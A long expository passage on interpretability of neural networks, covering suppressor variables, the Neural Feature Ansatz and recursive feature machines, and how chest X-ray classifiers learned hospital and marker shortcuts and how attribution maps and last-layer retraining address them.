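Researchers who object to crediting suppressors mainly worry about what readers will conclude. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) distinguish two meanings of an important input: one that influences the model's decision, and one that is statistically related to the target. They argue that an explanation should highlight only the second kind. In their example, a blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs by sex. A good model uses sex to subtract the right baseline. A clinician who learns that sex was important to the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

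*Feature salience* (2026) points out that the same mistake, crediting suppressors, gives false leads to scientists looking for causes and useless advice to people who want a different outcome. For example, recording a different sex for a patient might change the patient's results without changing their health.

On the other hand, the credit describes what the model does. In the Gaussian example, replacing $x_2$ with its average of 0 lowers the accuracy from 90.2% to 86.8%. Shuffling its values between cases lowers it further, to 84.1%, because the classifier then subtracts unrelated noise. An engineer deciding whether the second sensor needs a backup has to know about this loss of accuracy, and a score of zero would suggest that the sensor could fail without consequence. In the medical example, two patients with the same marker level can receive different diagnoses because one is a man and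 the other a woman. An auditor who used Haufe's pattern to check whether the model uses sex would wrongly conclude that it does not.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues can reply that readers do not take "important" in the engineer's sense. That is plausible, but a calculation on a classifier cannot show how readers understand the word. Their criterion also has trouble with inputs that matter only in combination. In the symmetry detector by Rumelhart and colleagues, none of the six inputs is associated with the label by itself, so the criterion would exclude all six, although together they determine the label.

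The stronger case is therefore that crediting $x_2$ is correct about the model but wrong about the disease, the brain or whatever else the data measure. *Feature salience* notes that a model may use a watermark on an image as a suppressor or as a shortcut, like a hospital's mark on an X-ray, and that attributions alone cannot distinguish the two. The difference matters when the data change. If the noise disappeared from both sensors in the Gaussian example, $x_1$ would equal the label, $x_2$ would be 0, and the classifier would never make a mistake. A classifier that relied on a shortcut would fail when the shortcut disappeared. To tell whether $x_2$, with its weight of −0.53, is a suppressor or a shortcut, someone has to check whether it is associated with the label in the data.

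## Why trained weights record what the output is sensitive to

A linear unit's weights are its input gradient, so each weight is the amount the output changes per unit change in that input. In a network with hidden units, the effect of a first-layer weight on the output also depends on the layers above it and on the particular input. But a layer's weights taken together still seem to be related to the gradients. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) proposed that training makes a layer's weights, combined in a particular way, match an average of the network's input gradients. They called this the Deep Neural Feature Ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer), which later papers mostly shorten to Neural Feature Ansatz. *Science* published a version of the work in March 2024.

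### The average gradient outer product

For one case, the input gradient is a list with one number per input. Multiplying every number in the list by every other gives a square table, the outer product of the gradient with itself. Averaging these tables over the $n$ training examples gives the average gradient outer product:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_p)\,\nabla f(x_p)^\top$$

A diagonal entry is the average squared gradient with respect to one input, so it measures how strongly the output responds to that input, whatever the sign. An off-diagonal entry is the average product of the gradients for two inputs. The eigenvector of $A$ with the largest eigenvalue is the combination of input changes that moves the output most, on average over the data.

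Suppose there are ten inputs, each independently +1 or −1, and the output is $x_1x_2$. The other eight inputs are irrelevant. The gradient is $x_2$ for the first input, $x_1$ for the second and 0 for the rest, so the only part of the outer product that can differ from zero is

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_2^2 & x_1x_2 \\ x_1x_2 & x_1^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The squares are always 1. The product $x_1x_2$ is +1 in half the cases and −1 in the others, so it averages to 0. The matrix therefore has ones on the diagonal for inputs 1 and 2 and zeros everywhere else. As in the symmetry detector, neither input predicts the output by itself.

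The matrix shows which inputs matter but not how they are combined. If the inputs are normally distributed instead, with mean 0 and variance 1, $x_1x_2$ and $(x_1^2 - x_2^2)/2$ have the same matrix.

### What the ansatz claims

Let $W$ hold the first layer's weights, with one row per hidden unit and one column per input. The product $W^\top W$ is a table of the same size as $A$. Its diagonal entry for an input is the sum of the squares of all the weights that leave that input. The ansatz is that after training

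$$W^\top W \propto A^s$$

for some positive power $s$. (A power of such a matrix keeps the eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power.) The 2022 preprint has plain proportionality, $s = 1$, and later work most often uses ½. For a deeper layer, the inputs to that layer take the place of the network's inputs.

In the example, every power of $A$ is $A$ itself, so the choice of $s$ makes no difference. A network can compute the product with two hidden units that square their totals, because

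$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$$

The two units have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) from the first two inputs and zeros from the other eight. In $W^\top W$, the diagonal entries for inputs 1 and 2 are both 1 + 1 = 2, and the entry that links them is 1 − 1 = 0. So $W^\top W = 2A$, as the ansatz requires.

### Faces, lipstick and stars

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers to detect rosy cheeks in photographs of celebrities, with 27,648 inputs per photograph. After training, the correlation between $W^\top W$ and $A$ was 0.99 for the first layer and above 0.78 for layers 2 to 5. On four tasks with the same photographs, the first-layer correlation ranged from 0.970 for neckties to 0.998 for smiles. Across 121 classification tasks on data tables, the median correlation was above 0.85. For those 121 tasks, the researchers started the first layer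 near zero and subtracted the starting weights before comparing, because random starting values obscure the correlation.

In another experiment, they trained two networks to recognise glasses, one with its first layer frozen at the random starting weights. Both fitted the training data equally well, but the network whose first layer could change made far fewer mistakes on new photographs. In that network, the diagonal of $W^\top W$, drawn as a picture, came to resemble a pair of glasses. The frozen layer had no such pattern, so a low training loss did not require a readable first layer.

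Plotting the matrix as an image can also reveal that a network relies on a shortcut. A network trained to detect lipstick was right on 90.79% of test photographs, but its matrix was brightest around the eyes. When the researchers gave every test face the same person's lips, accuracy fell by only 3.66%. When they replaced the region around the eyes where the matrix was brightest, it fell by 27.22%, to slightly above chance. Presumably people who wear lipstick in these photographs often wear eye make-up too. In a third experiment, the researchers put a small gold star in the corner of every picture of a truck and a black star in every picture of a plane, and the network relied on the star alone.

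Radhakrishnan and colleagues argue that the ansatz explains such shortcuts. Changing a simple pattern that correlates closely with the label has a large effect on the output, so training reinforces that pattern. This explanation is incomplete because the ansatz only relates two properties of the same network. It implies that a network whose output depends on the star will have large weights from the star's pixels, but it doesn't explain why the output came to depend on the star rather than the truck. Gradient starvation, in which an easy pattern shrinks the error signal before a harder one can develop, is a better candidate for explaining that dependence.

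### Learning the same features without backpropagation

The matrix $A$ can be computed for any predictor with a gradient, which led Radhakrishnan and colleagues to a learning method without hidden layers. It builds on kernel machines, which make a prediction for a new case from its similarity to each training example. In their version, similarity falls off exponentially with distance. Fitting the machine only requires solving a set of linear equations for one coefficient per training example. An ordinary kernel machine uses a measure of distance fixed in advance, so it cannot learn to ignore an input.

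A recursive feature machine adds this step. After fitting the kernel machine, it computes $A$ for the fitted predictor. It then measures the distance between two cases $x$ and $z$ as

$$\sqrt{(x-z)^\top M\,(x-z)}$$

where $M$ is $A$ or a power of it, fits the machine again, and repeats the cycle a few times.

In the ten-input example, two cases that agree on inputs 1 and 2 and differ on the other eight have the same label but start √32 ≈ 5.7 apart. Two cases that differ only on input 1 have opposite labels but start only 2 apart. If $M$ is the exact matrix, the first distance becomes 0 and the second is still 2.

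*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) includes a harder version of this example with 50 inputs, in which the label depended on the sign of a product of two, three or four of them. The method identified the right inputs using 500 examples for products of two, 5,000 for products of three and 50,000 for products of four.

On the 121 data tables, recursive feature machines averaged 85.37% accuracy, compared with 83.76% for the same kernel machine without the feature step and 79.37% for neural networks. On 12 tasks with the celebrity photographs, the top eigenvector of $M$ had a correlation above 0.99 with the top eigenvector of a neural network's first layer. So backpropagation is not needed to find these features, at least for first layers on such tasks.

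A model can even find good features before it has enough data to predict well. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, studied ±1 inputs and a target that depends on only a few directions, meaning weighted sums of the inputs. With 100 inputs and a target of degree 4, a kernel machine needs on the order of 100⁴, or 100 million, examples to predict accurately. But if the part of the target with degree 2 or less already involves every relevant direction, the matrix from a single fit finds the directions with somewhat more than 100², or 10,000, examples. The proof requires each direction to be spread over many inputs, so it does not cover $x_1x_2$. Repeating the cycle on the same data can amplify errors from one round to the next. For a linear version of the method, *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory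 Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) proves that the resulting drift shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples.

### Why the match appears early in training

Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, traced the match to the form of the gradient descent update. Let $g$ be the list of rates at which the output changes with each hidden unit's total input. By the chain rule, the input gradient is $W^\top g$, so

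$$A = W^\top K\,W$$

where $K$ is the average of $g g^\top$ over the examples. The two matrices in the ansatz therefore differ only by the $K$ in the middle.

The same $g$ also determines how the weights change, because each example changes $W$ by step size times error times $g x^\top$. Take two hidden units that pass on their totals unchanged and feed the output through weights of 2 and −1, so that $g$ = (2, −1). All first-layer weights start at 0, the inputs are (1, 2), the target is 1 and the step size is 0.1. One step gives the first unit the weights (0.2, 0.4) and the second (−0.1, −0.2). Then

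$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.05 & 0.10 \\ 0.10 & 0.20 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.50 \\ 0.50 & 1.00 \end{pmatrix}$$

since the input gradient is now 2 × (0.2, 0.4) − (−0.1, −0.2) = (0.5, 1). The second matrix is exactly five times the first. Both are multiples of the input's outer product with itself, because the update copied the input into the weights of both units.

With many examples the match is no longer automatic. Let $S$ be the table of similarities between examples, where the entry for examples $p$ and $q$ is $g_p \cdot g_q$, and let $e_p$ be the error on example $p$. At the start of training, the weight changes contribute to $W^\top W$ in proportion to

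$$\sum_{p,q} e_p e_q\, S_{pq}\, x_p x_q^\top$$

and to $A$ in proportion to the same sum with $S^2$ in place of $S$. A matrix and its square have the same eigenvectors, so the two sums are often close, and they are exactly proportional if all the non-zero eigenvalues of $S$ are equal.

Beaglehole and colleagues tested whether $K$ lines up with the weights. When they trained a network on the sum $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_4 + x_4x_5 + x_5x_1$, the final correlation was 0.93. It fell to 0.53 when they replaced $K$ with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. They also proved that the correlation between the two contributions tends to 1 for data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, if the network has one extremely wide hidden layer and the target has a linear part. The proof covers only the first instant of training. The match can fail even then for other data,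 as they showed with a data set whose labels made the two contributions nearly unrelated.

If the starting weights are large, the network can fit the data without changing them much, so $W^\top W$ mostly reflects their random initial values.

### Where the match is proved and where it fails

The 2022 preprint proves the ansatz in several restricted settings, such as training on a single example from zero weights. Its most general theorem covers networks of any depth but assumes that the layers above the first have random weights. Random upper layers make $K$ proportional to the identity matrix, so the ansatz holds for any first layer, trained or not. The theorem therefore does little to explain what training adds.

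Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved an exact version for linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. With two layers the output is $W_2W_1x$, so $A = W_1^\top W_2^\top W_2 W_1$. If the layers start out balanced, meaning that $W_2^\top W_2 = W_1W_1^\top$, training in very small steps keeps them balanced. Substituting gives

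$$A = (W_1^\top W_1)^2$$

and the right power is ½. With $L$ layers it is $1/L$. Weight decay removes the need for a balanced start, because it shrinks any imbalance exponentially.

Their counterexample uses ReLU units, which pass on a positive total and output zero otherwise. The target is the sum of two such units, one for each input, and the four combinations of signs are equally likely. Apart from rescaling, the only network with two hidden units and no constant terms that computes it has the identity matrix as $W^\top W$. But both units are on in a quarter of cases, so

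$$A = \frac14\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and no positive power of this matrix has zeros off the diagonal. The network fits perfectly and the ansatz is false. On the measure that most of the experiments use, though, the failure is mild: the cosine similarity between $W^\top W$ and the square root of $A$ is 0.97. A high score is thus compatible with a relation that does not hold exactly. Adding a third hidden unit with weights (1, 1), which the output ignores, makes the match exact without changing the function.

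Boix-Adsera and colleagues built a much worse case. The target is $0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, and all but about one in 100,000 examples have the inputs (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point the output responds only to inputs 1 and 2, at a rate of 0.02 each, so these inputs dominate the average. The weights mostly encode $x_3x_4$, which has a coefficient 50 times larger but matters only in the rare examples. After training, the cosine similarity between $A$ and $W^\top W$ was below 0.068.

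They offer a rival formula that did much better here, with a similarity of 0.994. When training with weight decay of strength $\lambda$ has converged, the pull of weight decay on each weight exactly balances the weight gradient. Multiplying that balance by $W^\top$ gives

$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{p=1}^{n} \frac{\partial \ell_p}{\partial x_p}\, x_p^\top$$

where $\ell_p$ is the loss on example $p$. The formula pairs each input with the gradient of the loss, where the ansatz pairs the gradient of the output with itself, and it has no power to tune. It also agreed better with the trained weights of networks for handwritten digits and small photographs. However, it needs weight decay, and for most of training its correlation with the weights is low. A recursive feature machine built on it scored 85.22% on the data tables, against 85.10% for the original in the same comparison, so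 the rival has not produced a better learning method.

*A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Nyström, 2026) proposes a weaker condition, that $W^\top W$ and $A$ share a set of eigenvectors, with no rule linking the eigenvalues. The ReLU counterexample meets this condition because every direction is an eigenvector of the identity matrix. But Nyström finds that training does not guarantee it. In experiments where the error fell about a thousandfold, one measure of mismatch inside the layers did not fall with it. The mismatch between $W^\top W$ and $A$ can also be small because larger mismatches from different sources cancel.

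### When the matrix matches a concept

Daniel Beaglehole claims in UC San Diego's *How Do Neural Networks Learn?* that with the formula "one can simply interpret which features the network is using". This is fair for the lipstick detector, where the bright region of the picture led the researchers to a shortcut that they confirmed by changing the eyes. The interpretation worked because each diagonal entry belonged to a pixel and the sensitive pixels formed a named part of the face. In deeper layers, each entry belongs to a hidden unit, which may not correspond to anything we can name.

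The eigenvectors do not always give a unique set of directions. In the $x_1x_2$ example, inputs 1 and 2 have equal eigenvalues, so the pair of directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) describes the matrix no better than the pair (1, 1) and (1, −1). Someone looking for "input 1" could just as correctly find "input 1 plus input 2".

For a linear model the input gradient is the same for every input, so $A = ww^\top$, where $w$ is the weight vector. The suppressor classifier's weights are (1, −0.632), so the diagonal is 1 for the first sensor and 0.4 for the suppressor. The suppressor therefore gets credit, as it does from the input gradient. Like the bright eyes in the lipstick detector's matrix, this credit shows what the output responds to, whether or not that matches the concept behind the label.

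## Chest X-ray classifiers that learned which hospital took the image

The lipstick detector's reliance on eye make-up harmed nobody, but the same kind of error matters more in medicine. Hospitals differ in how they take X-rays and in how many of their patients are ill, so a network trained on images from several hospitals can lower its loss by recognising the hospital. The hospital is a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the label in the training data, but not for the reason people want, and can fail elsewhere.

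### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays, with 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from an Indiana University network. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Part of this gap reflected sicker patients, since most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling also contributed, because Mount Sinai cases counted as positive even when the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

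They trained the same type of image network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together. They tested each version on patients it had not seen from those two hospitals, and on all the Indiana images as an outside test. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

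| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network's AUC was 0.931 on the pooled test but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The pooled AUC is higher because it also counts pairs of patients from different hospitals. Going by the pneumonia rates, about 73% of all sick-healthy pairs in the pooled test consist of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from NIH, about 2% are the other way round, and in the remaining 25% both patients come from the same hospital. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets the 73% right and the 2% wrong, and ties on the rest, so its AUC is 0.73 + 0.25/2, or about 0.86. Zech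 and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule of this kind. To reach 0.931, the network must have ranked about 98% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly. It seems unlikely to have done so from the lungs alone, since it ranked only 73% to 81% of pairs correctly within either hospital.

A separate network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. When the NIH images were divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The corners contributed strongly, as did the metal tokens that technicians place beside a patient to show left and right. Because these results come from the network that recognises hospitals, they show that the information was available, but not which parts of it the pneumonia networks used.

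The problem also existed within one hospital. A network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency department scans without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the files from one had inverted greys and distinctive text. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

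Their best evidence comes from an experiment that controlled how well the hospital predicted the disease. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and 5% with pneumonia, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
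| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on test images from the hospitals it was trained on, whichever hospital had more cases. The Indiana scores are much less certain, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and each score could be off by nearly 0.1. The shortcut therefore clearly inflated the scores at the training hospitals, but the damage elsewhere is harder to measure. In the first table, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest Indiana score of the three, though it was still far below the 0.931 that network scored at its training hospitals.

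### How a marker earns its weight

A small example with invented numbers shows how the update rule favours a marker. There are 100 sick and 100 healthy patients. A metal token of a certain style appears in the images of 90 sick and 10 healthy patients. A cloudy patch in the lung, which a radiologist would look for, appears in 70 sick and 20 healthy patients. One hidden unit outputs 1 when the token is present, another outputs 1 when the patch is present, and both feed an output unit whose weights start at 0.

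The output unit turns its total into a probability of pneumonia, and with the cross-entropy loss the error for each image is the target minus that probability. At the start the probability is 0.5 for everyone, so the error is +0.5 for every sick patient and −0.5 for every healthy one. With a step size of 1, each weight changes by the average of error times input:

- for the token: 0.5 × (90 − 10) / 200 = 0.2
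- for the patch: 0.5 × (70 − 20) / 200 = 0.125

The token gets 1.6 times as much credit on the first update. The calculation uses only how often each unit came on for sick and for healthy patients, not whether the unit detects metal or lung tissue. Backpropagation also carries this difference back to earlier layers, so on the next step the weights that detect the token get larger corrections too, other things being equal.

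If the token and the patch are independent within the sick group and within the healthy group, training ends with weights of 4.39 for the token and 2.23 for the patch, plus a constant of −3.18. An image with only the token scores 1.21 and is classified as sick, while one with only the patch scores −0.95 and is classified as healthy. The decision always follows the token and is right for 90% of patients, compared with 75% for a classifier that used only the patch.

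The classifier calls every patient healthy at a new hospital that never uses this token, and every patient sick at one that uses it for everybody. The patch still changes the scores, so the AUC at either hospital is 0.75, but the threshold no longer separates sick patients from healthy ones.

### COVID-19 classifiers and their image archives

In 2020, many groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee pointed out that these groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

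They rebuilt such a dataset. The positive images came from an online collection of 408 X-rays from 262 patients, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers. The negative ones came from the same NIH archive that Zech and colleagues had used. For comparison, they built a second dataset from the region of Valencia in Spain, with 96,270 negative images from one hospital and 1,596 positive images from several hospitals in the same regional system. (These are the sizes of the archives before the researchers removed unsuitable views.)

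If the invented example had data like these, the token would appear on all 100 sick patients and none of the healthy ones. The first update would then change the token's weight twice as much as the patch's. After that, gradient starvation would leave little gradient to update the patch's weight.

DeGrave and colleagues' networks did very well on new images from the dataset they were trained on, but lost half of their predictive performance (presumably half of their advantage over guessing) on the other dataset. This happened whichever dataset the networks were trained on, although the researchers had expected the Spanish data to contain fewer shortcuts because they came from one region.

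They also tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better on outside data, so model size did not explain it. The gap persisted when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. They ran this check because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so the positive Spanish images might have shown less obvious disease than those from scientific papers.

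### What the gradient maps revealed, and how the researchers checked them

To find out which parts of an image mattered, DeGrave and colleagues used an attribution method called Expected Gradients. It compares the image of interest $x$ with another image $x'$, here a COVID-negative X-ray from the training data. It then blends $x'$ gradually into $x$ and records each pixel's input gradient along the way. The score for pixel $i$ is the gradient times the difference between the two images at that pixel, averaged over the steps of the blend and over many comparison images:

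$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $f$ is the network's output, and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets the proportions of the blend. With a single comparison image, the method is Integrated Gradients.

As with SHAP, an input's score in a linear model is its weight times its distance from its average. In the invented example, with averages taken over the healthy patients, a patient with both the token and the patch has a score of 4.39 × (1 − 0.1) = 3.95 for the token and 2.23 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.79 for the patch. A map of these scores would show the token more than twice as bright as the lung.

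The real maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the left and right markers, the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. In some images, they highlighted arrows and other annotations that appeared only in the online collection. In one COVID-positive image, the diaphragm was the only highlighted region. Radiologists do not routinely use these areas to look for COVID-19.

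A bright edge is hard to interpret because it could reflect the image border, the patient's posture or the direction of the X-ray beam. So the researchers trained two image generators, one to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and one to do the reverse. The generators changed how cloudy the lungs looked, as a radiologist would expect, so the classifiers could have learned from real signs of disease. But the generators also often added or removed markers and altered the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the class they had been made to resemble.

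Then they edited the images. In one pair, they exchanged only the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they exchanged 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score as much. They also moved the shoulders of a negative image up into the corners, because shoulders tended to sit at the top border in positive images. This multiplied the predicted odds by about 700, and only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

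These edits change what the map highlights, so their effect on the output tests whether the explanation is faithful. The map alone could not have shown that a marker was enough to change a diagnosis.

The outside test could also miss shortcuts that work at more than one hospital. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the beam on images from either dataset, so a classifier could use these without losing accuracy at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues had raised a similar concern about pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. A network that detected chest tubes could score well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients who need the diagnosis most.

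DeGrave and colleagues had reason to suspect a shortcut before they drew any maps. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that they audited hundreds of models and classified thousands of X-rays. In a 2021 account by the University of Washington's Allen School, Janizek warns that a system might appear to work well on a handful of X-rays, and that its problems become clear only over many. DeGrave thought it safe to assume that clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent. At least one of them, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it to treat patients or only for research.

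### Comparing the maps with radiologists' markings

Another test of a map is whether it highlights the abnormality a radiologist would point to. In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared seven map-making methods with outlines radiologists had drawn on chest X-rays. All seven located abnormalities less accurately than a separate group of radiologists. Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients at a network's last convolutional layer to produce a coarse map, generally did best. It fell furthest short of the radiologists on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes.

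More lenient tests give better results. *PulmoX-Net*, which describes a classifier for several lung conditions, had clinicians review 100 Grad-CAM maps. The bright area at least partly matched the expected region in 95% of them, and 9% visibly highlighted an irrelevant artefact. This test was lenient because it counted partial matches and used only images that the network had classified correctly.

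Even heatmaps that agree closely with radiologists would not rule out a shortcut. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a study by Bassi and Attux in which the heatmaps matched the areas radiologists considered important, but the experiments still found a bias in the dataset. A network can use the lungs and the marker together, as the small example does. Blurriness or contrast inside the lungs can also act as a shortcut, and the heatmap would still look reasonable.

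*Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* averages Grad-CAM maps over two batches of 200 random X-rays. The lungs are brightest in these averages, and the paper concludes that the model did not use shortcuts at the borders. But an average can easily miss a marker that appears in only some images and in different corners.

### Whether people find a shortcut nobody mentioned

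In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately gave networks shortcuts to learn by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added the same signal to images it had assigned to other classes and measured the share it then moved to the chosen class. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% moved and "normal" if fewer than 10% did.

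Because the researchers knew the right answer, they could score how closely each map resembled an ideal one, on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. For hand X-rays with a tag, the ideal map lights up only the tag. Maps from networks that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.67 for three methods and 0.81 for Guided Backprop. So the maps do show a visible shortcut when the image contains it, though they were unreliable for the blurred background. Maps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61. Someone who saw the tag light up could easily conclude that a sound network relied on it.

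A person who doesn't know about the tag may be looking at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of spurious and normal networks on such images and concluded that the maps gave no useful warning. Their results are a little more favourable than that, because the maps did differ for three of the four methods, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But someone checking a single network has no second map to compare.

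They then ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Each participant rated whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers randomly chose which participants to tell in advance about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
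|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines in advance, such as stripes. Among people who had not heard about shortcuts, the spurious model's median rating was 4 without an explanation, and no explanation brought it below 3. The explanations had some effect, but a one-point difference means little here, because people who had heard about shortcuts and saw only predictions rated the spurious model higher than the normal one. Only people who knew what to look for and saw TCAV explanations clearly rejected the spurious model. The study used dog images, so it doesn't show how well radiologists would do with X-rays.

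*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. Both positions can be true if the maps of spurious and normal networks differ in ways that a program can measure but a person looking at one map does not notice.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may have failed to learn the intended feature, or it may have learned it and given it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that the second case is common. They used Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of land birds and water birds onto backgrounds of land or water. In the usual training set of 4,795 pictures, only 240 have a background that does not match the bird.

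A network that trained only on matching backgrounds got 38.4% of pictures right in whichever combination of bird and background it handled worst. When the backgrounds of the test pictures were replaced with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. The first network had learned a good bird detector, but the background outweighed it on the original pictures.

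These networks had already trained on a large set of ordinary photographs, which may have taught them about birds. The researchers therefore ran another test that didn't depend on this earlier training. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and something harder to classify in its bottom half, such as a coat or a dress. When the two halves always agreed in training, the network followed the digit and misclassified every image where they disagreed. A linear classifier trained on the outputs of the network's last convolutional layer could still classify the bottom half accurately. This failed when the bottom half showed cars and trucks, which are much harder to classify than digits, unless the halves disagreed in a few training images.

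The remedy is to keep every layer except the last unchanged, and refit the last layer on a small set of images in which the shortcut does not predict the label. In the example with the token, this means refitting the two output weights on patients among whom the token is equally common in the sick and the healthy. The token's weight goes to 0, the patch's weight stays at 2.23, and the constant becomes −0.98. The classifier is then right for 75% of patients at any hospital. This is lower than the 90% it reached where it was trained, but it does not depend on the token.

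Kirichenko and colleagues report that this simple step matched or beat methods that need much more computation on standard tests, and that it took minutes on one graphics processor for large photograph classifiers. It worked much better with images held out from training than with the original training images.

Pezeshki and colleagues' result on gradient starvation concerns a network's final response to a weak feature, so an earlier layer may still compute that feature well. But refitting requires someone to know the shortcut and to have images in which it doesn't predict the diagnosis. The first COVID-19 dataset contained none, because every positive image came from the online collection. A hospital would have to gather X-rays of infected and healthy patients from the same machines before refitting.

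### More recent checks on medical images

A classifier's performance can drop even when the hospital stays the same. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two groups of patients from one institution. The AUC was 0.76 for the first group, 9,860 patients from February 2020 to February 2021, and 0.67 for the second, 5,893 patients from March 2020 to January 2022. A shortcut may or may not have caused the drop, since the patients and the disease also changed over that period.

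Researchers can also audit the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* builds networks, called detectives, that each respond to one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate a dataset's COVID-positive images from its negative ones, a diagnostic model could use that property as a shortcut. This method detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

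This method avoids the difficulty that Adebayo and colleagues found, because it doesn't depend on someone noticing a shortcut in a map. But it finds only the shortcuts that someone has thought to test for. A classifier that passes the tests for sharpness and contrast may still rely on metal tokens or the position of a patient's shoulders.

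## Image classifiers that use patterns people cannot see

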